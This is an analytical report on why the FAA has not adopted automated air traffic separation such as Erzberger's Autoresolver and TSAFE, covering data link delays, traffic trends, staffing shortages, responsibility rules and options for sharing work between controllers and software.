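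TCAS provides a small precedent for shifting responsibility away from the controller. Federal regulations let a pilot depart from a clearance to follow a TCAS instruction. Once the pilot starts to do so, the controller is no longer responsible under the rulebook for separating that aircraft until it returns to its assigned altitude or the controller sees that standard separation has been restored. TSAFE would fit this model fairly well, since it would also act briefly and only in an emergency, but the Autoresolver would fit it badly because it would handle ordinary flights for hours.

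The new orders would also have to settle who is responsible for the software's mistakes. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent manslaughter over the Überlingen collision. Three of them were managers, so courts can already hold people responsible besides the controller who gave the instruction. With automated separation, those people might include whoever approved or maintained the software. This possibility could make an agency cautious, but there is little evidence that it influenced the FAA.

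Controllers are responsible for separation today because the rules require it. The state of the equipment may explain why the FAA has left those rules unchanged.

### Data link came late

The FAA's en route data link service started in 2019, about seven years after Erzberger had expected many airliners to be ready for it. The agency originally planned to cover all 20 centres in the contiguous United States by the end of that year.

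According to the FAA's *NAC Data Comm* (2024), a briefing for its industry advisers, the deadline slipped five times, to mid-2025. The agency blamed the pandemic and faults in how aircraft equipment worked with the ground network. In December 2024 the service ran around the clock at 17 centres and part-time at two more, and had yet to start at New York. A further set of functions had slipped from 2021 to the end of 2029. Many operators had counted on those functions when they decided to buy the equipment, so the delay weakened the case for buying more.

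By then 8,707 aircraft had the equipment, including foreign and business aircraft. In October 2024, 41 percent of airline flights in en route airspace used it. Over three months in mid-2025, 3,689 general aviation aircraft and 3,473 aircraft of the main airlines used the en route service, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025).

The service is still uneven. In August 2026 the FAA had temporarily switched off route messages at the New York and Washington centres, although Washington was due to resume within a week, according to the *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) from L3Harris, the FAA's data link contractor. L3Harris tells crews to use voice for urgent requests to avoid a storm. If four messages in a row fail, the system ends the aircraft's session and the crew goes back to voice.

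Several of the problems in the newsletter would matter more if no controller were following each exchange:

- Some flight management computers, including certain versions on the Boeing 737, load the wrong waypoint when two waypoints have the same name. A similar confusion shut down the British flight-planning system in 2023.
- Some Airbus crews have changed course without a clearance. After seven and a half minutes without an answer to a request, the display shows a reminder, and they mistook it for approval.
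- About a quarter of data link problems come from crews who don't respond to certain messages. In Erzberger's design, a new trajectory takes effect only after the pilot replies.

Despite these faults, data link also prevents errors. According to the FAA's 2024 figures, it has stopped more than 2.1 million cases at towers and en route centres in which a pilot would have read back an instruction wrongly. But the Autoresolver's safety depends on each aircraft flying exactly the path in the ground system's database, so it would need a reliable automatic check for these faults.

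Coverage also falls well short of the final stage Erzberger wanted, which extended down to 10,000 feet and into the approach corridors of large airports. The FAA requires coverage only above 16,000 feet and around airports that send departure clearances by data link, and it has no plans to offer the service at approach facilities. Aircraft may use the en route service only if their combination of equipment is on an approved list. In July 2026 the FAA's *En-Route CPDLC Participation List* (2026) still included Airbus A350s with software that made message delivery less reliable until their owners updated it.

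### Why mixed traffic keeps the radio in use

A conflict involves two aircraft, so partial coverage has awkward effects. Suppose 41 percent of flights can receive instructions by data link and mix at random with the rest:

| Aircraft in the conflict with data link | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Both | 17% |
| One | 48% |
| Neither | 35% |

The Autoresolver moves only one aircraft to resolve a conflict, so it could in principle solve up to 65 percent of these conflicts by data link. In nearly three-quarters of those, it would have no choice about which aircraft to move. A controller would have to solve the remaining third of the conflicts by voice, in the same airspace, while keeping track of what the computer was doing. The controller would still need a full picture of the traffic, so the workload would fall by much less than 65 percent.

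The real shares could be better, since some aircraft carry the equipment without using it, and airliners at high altitude are more likely to have it. The FAA could also improve them by requiring data link, which remains voluntary for domestic U.S. flights. Europe required it for most flights above 28,500 feet, but technical problems delayed the deadline from 2015 to 2020.

Delays in deploying data link are the best-documented obstacle, and they are enough to explain why Erzberger's timetable failed. They are a weaker explanation for why controllers are still responsible for separation in 2026. Data link coverage at high altitude is now probably good enough for a limited trial of automatic route changes, but the FAA has announced no plan for one.

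### Traffic did not double

Erzberger argued for full automation on the assumption that demand would at least double by 2020. But traffic is 16 percent below its record level, set in fiscal year 2000, according to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. Flights under instrument rules have increased only slightly over the past ten years.

This removed most of the pressure to act. The FAA had handled more traffic in 2000 with controllers issuing instructions by voice, so it could keep using that method. There are still local bottlenecks, especially around New York and in storms, but national traffic never reached the level at which Erzberger thought the existing method would fail.

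The FAA could also get more out of its workforce more cheaply with better scheduling software. Controllers spent an average of 4.7 hours of each eight-hour shift handling traffic in 2008 and 4.0 hours in 2025. The agency still makes its schedules by hand, and it thinks better software could raise the figure to more than five hours, a gain of about 25 percent. Erzberger forecast a similar productivity gain, 10 to 30 percent, from the initial version of his system, but scheduling software poses none of the same certification problems.

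That hope may be too optimistic, because fewer rest periods could mean more tired controllers. The FAA has not given weak demand as its reason for losing interest in automated separation. That explanation is an inference, but it fits the record well. The strongest argument for accepting the risk of automation was that the airspace would otherwise run out of capacity, and that has not happened.

### Replacing old equipment came first

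ERAM, the en route computer system meant to house the Autoresolver and TSAFE, was also late. The FAA finished installing it in 2015, about five years after Erzberger had expected. The agency is now replacing radars, radios, voice switches and much of the network that connects its facilities. Some of this equipment is decades old.

The first phase of the new modernisation programme will cost about $16 billion, more than the $12.5 billion Congress has provided (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). The administration is asking for another $50.1 billion. At a hearing on 1 December 2026, Representative Troy Nehls called NextGen, the previous modernisation programme, "an absolute failure" and said that the FAA had deployed less than 20 percent of it (Skinner, 2026, *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*). Nehls's figure is a politician's estimate, but his criticism shows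 how little patience the FAA can expect for another ambitious programme.

Even ordinary equipment replacements can disrupt traffic. In November 2026, departures stopped nationwide for nearly five hours. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, traced the halt to problems that began on 21 October, when a technician tried to install new communications equipment in Arkansas, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Because the FAA has to keep traffic moving while it replaces equipment, it has good reason to change as little else as possible at the same time.

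Cost is a documented constraint, but it doesn't fully explain what the FAA chooses to buy. The agency's 2026 plan includes digital twins, machine learning and 4D trajectories, which automated separation would also use. But the FAA wants to use them to plan traffic well before departure and to advise controllers.

### Trust, the union and the government

Erzberger wrote in 2006 that "perhaps the biggest challenge will not be technical but cultural." He asked whether airspace users, operators and the public would accept automated separation in place of controllers. He offered no evidence either way, and their acceptance has not been tested in practice because nobody has put the full system into service.

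The role of the controllers' union is easier to assess for advisory tools than for full automation. Controllers' distrust was one reason the approach spacing tool failed, and in 2026 the union complained that the FAA had not involved it in SMART. According to FLYING Magazine, the FAA also left the union out of the new staffing plan, and the union thinks the plan's model relies on faulty research.

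These are complaints about consultation and staffing, which a union could make while supporting automation. They are weak evidence that the union blocked the Advanced Airspace Concept, which the FAA never formally proposed to adopt. The union also may not speak for all controllers. In *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*, Giaritelli (2026) reports that more than 400 self-identified controllers warned that the system was at breaking point.

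The government's current position is clearer. In September 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI and described tools that would give controllers information, such as possible routes around storms. According to the headline of Ryan's report, AI will assist controllers, not replace them. This policy doesn't explain why the FAA held back in earlier decades, but it makes a transfer of responsibility unlikely in the next few years.

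### The case for a limit, and the reply

In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, argued on principle for keeping controllers in charge. Christopher Wickens, the psychologist who later led the study of false conflict alerts, chaired the report's panel.

The panel was willing to automate the gathering and display of information to a high degree, and to let computers make decisions and act on them where uncertainty and risk were low. Where they were higher, it wanted computers to do no more than suggest a preferred action. Designers who wanted more automation than that would have to keep controllers from losing their alertness, their awareness of the traffic and their skills, and make sure that people could recover from a failure.

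NASA's later experiments support the panel's concern about recovery, at least in dense traffic. But controllers also make mistakes, so limiting automation also carries risk. Many of the operational errors that NASA replayed began with a controller's altitude clearance, and a computer that checked or replaced those clearances could have prevented some of the errors.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a decision high-risk. Nearly all separation decisions are high-risk if the measure is whether they could end in a collision. But if the measure is how much time is left to correct a mistake, the Autoresolver's routine decisions are safer to automate than TSAFE's. A poor instruction from the Autoresolver eight minutes before a conflict usually leaves time for another attempt, for TSAFE and for a controller, while one from TSAFE in the last minute leaves almost none.

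The comparison changes if it includes what would happen without the automation. TSAFE would act only when a loss of separation was close and nobody had prevented it, so even an imperfect turn would usually be better than doing nothing, provided the alert was true. The Autoresolver, by contrast, would replace controllers at a task they nearly always do well, so it would have to be extremely reliable just to match them. The panel's rule is a sensible default, but it isn't enough to decide whether to allow a backup that acts only when people have failed.

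### What the staff shortage changes

A shortage of controllers strengthens the case for automated help. In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers against a target of 12,563, with another 4,000 in training. It hired a record 2,235 trainees in the fiscal year that ended in September but was still about 1,500 certified controllers short, according to Daleo (2026) in *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains*. Trainees usually need two to three years to qualify, and many drop out. The FAA expects 743 to leave its academy in fiscal 2026. It projects 11,312 certified controllers at the end of fiscal 2028, still about 1,250 below the current target.

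The gap looked much larger a year earlier. AIN (2026) reports that the FAA cut the target from 14,633. Most of the reduction comes from a new assumption about how much of their time at work controllers can spend on operational duties. Under the old target, the FAA would have been about 3,600 short in April.

The FAA has covered its controller shortage with compulsory overtime, which rose from 2.4 percent of working time in 2008 to 7.3 percent in 2025, when it cost $259 million. The agency warns that chronic overtime leads to fatigue and burnout. *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that shortages were still affecting several major airports. A fair comparison between automation and the current system would have to account for tired controllers rather than assume full staffing and rested ones.

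But the Autoresolver would not fill most of the gap. The table shows the breakdown for September 2025, the latest month for which the FAA gives one.

| Facilities | Target for 2026 | Certified controllers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route centres | 5,068 | 4,362 | 706 |
| Towers and approach facilities | 7,495 | 6,331 | 1,164 |

More than 60 percent of the controller shortfall was in towers and approach facilities. Erzberger planned to automate en route airspace first, reach approach corridors last and leave the control of runways to people. An automated system would also save few positions if the FAA kept enough controllers on duty to take over from it. The shortage justifies using software to reduce workload and catch errors, but there is little reason to expect separation software to let the FAA manage with fewer people soon.

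### Ways to share the work

Several arrangements fall between today's system and the mature Advanced Airspace Concept, and they differ in how much a controller has to do before an instruction reaches the aircraft.

| Arrangement | Who would be responsible | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Controller | Quicker, better solutions in busy traffic | The controller still has to check and approve each one |
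| Automatic unless vetoed | Controller until the system acts, or throughout | Protection if the controller misses a conflict | A veto means little when time is short |
| Automation of selected aircraft or airspace | The system for its share | Real relief from routine work | Difficult boundaries between the two |
| Full automation, with people managing failures | The system | Large gain in capacity | People could not take over dense traffic |

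An advice-only system is the easiest to introduce. It stays within the National Research Council's limit, doesn't change who is responsible for separation, and could use the existing data link. In Homola's experiment, the Autoresolver's suggestions reduced losses of separation only in heavier traffic, so the benefit would come mainly in the busiest sectors and hours. Controllers might approve suggestions without checking them properly, as Homola's participants seemed to do when traffic tripled.

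The value of a controller's veto depends on the time available to use it. Erzberger's first transition step would have given the controller about six minutes to cancel a route change. In Homola's scenarios, a conflict arose roughly every four minutes at ordinary traffic levels, so a controller could examine each change properly, but at triple traffic one arose every 25 to 30 seconds. The controller would still have been responsible for separation under Erzberger's plan, and so would have been blamed for route changes they had been too busy to cancel.

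TSAFE's version gives the controller a minute at most but transfers responsibility to the system when it acts. This is fairer, and it protects aircraft when the controller has not responded. But a false alert would do more harm than it does now, because it would turn an aircraft that was in no danger. The FAA would need to know how often false alerts occur in en route traffic before allowing TSAFE to act automatically, and NASA's published comparisons with Conflict Alert don't give that rate. TSAFE could first run silently alongside the existing system for a year or more, so engineers could compare its proposed turns with what controllers and aircraft actually did.

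Automating only some aircraft would take more work off the controller. But if the computer handled a random 41 percent of the flights in a sector, almost half the conflicts would involve one aircraft managed by the computer and one by the controller. The Maastricht approach, which gives the computer the simplest flights, should produce fewer of these conflicts, but it would still need a firm rule for which of the two aircraft moves.

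Automating a whole block of high airspace, as Erzberger proposed, would avoid most of this. Handovers at the boundary would still be difficult because aircraft entering or leaving the block would be climbing or descending, when predictions are least accurate. Unequipped aircraft might have to fly lower and burn more fuel. The FAA imposed a similar restriction in 2005, when it halved the vertical separation standard between 29,000 and 41,000 feet and largely limited that airspace to aircraft with sufficiently accurate altitude equipment.

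Erzberger also suggested letting each sector controller decide when to hand an aircraft to the automation. This would help controllers build trust gradually, but they would be most tempted to hand over traffic when they were busiest, which is also when they would find it hardest to take it back.

A high-altitude trial would be safest at current traffic levels, with enough controllers on duty to resume control, but under those conditions it would not add capacity or save staff. Its benefits would be fewer errors, lighter workload and, above all, a failure rate measured in real traffic, which no simulation has been able to provide. The FAA would have to pay for the trial before airlines saw much return. Nelson's analysis had already identified this problem with AERA in the 1980s.

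Full automation would bring the large gains in capacity, but people could no longer serve as a practical backup for a whole sector. The software, its independent backup and the equipment they share would have to be reliable enough on their own. Erzberger thought this was worth attempting because he expected traffic to double. There are now fewer flights than in 2000, so the FAA would be taking on the design's hardest safety problem to gain capacity it does not yet need.
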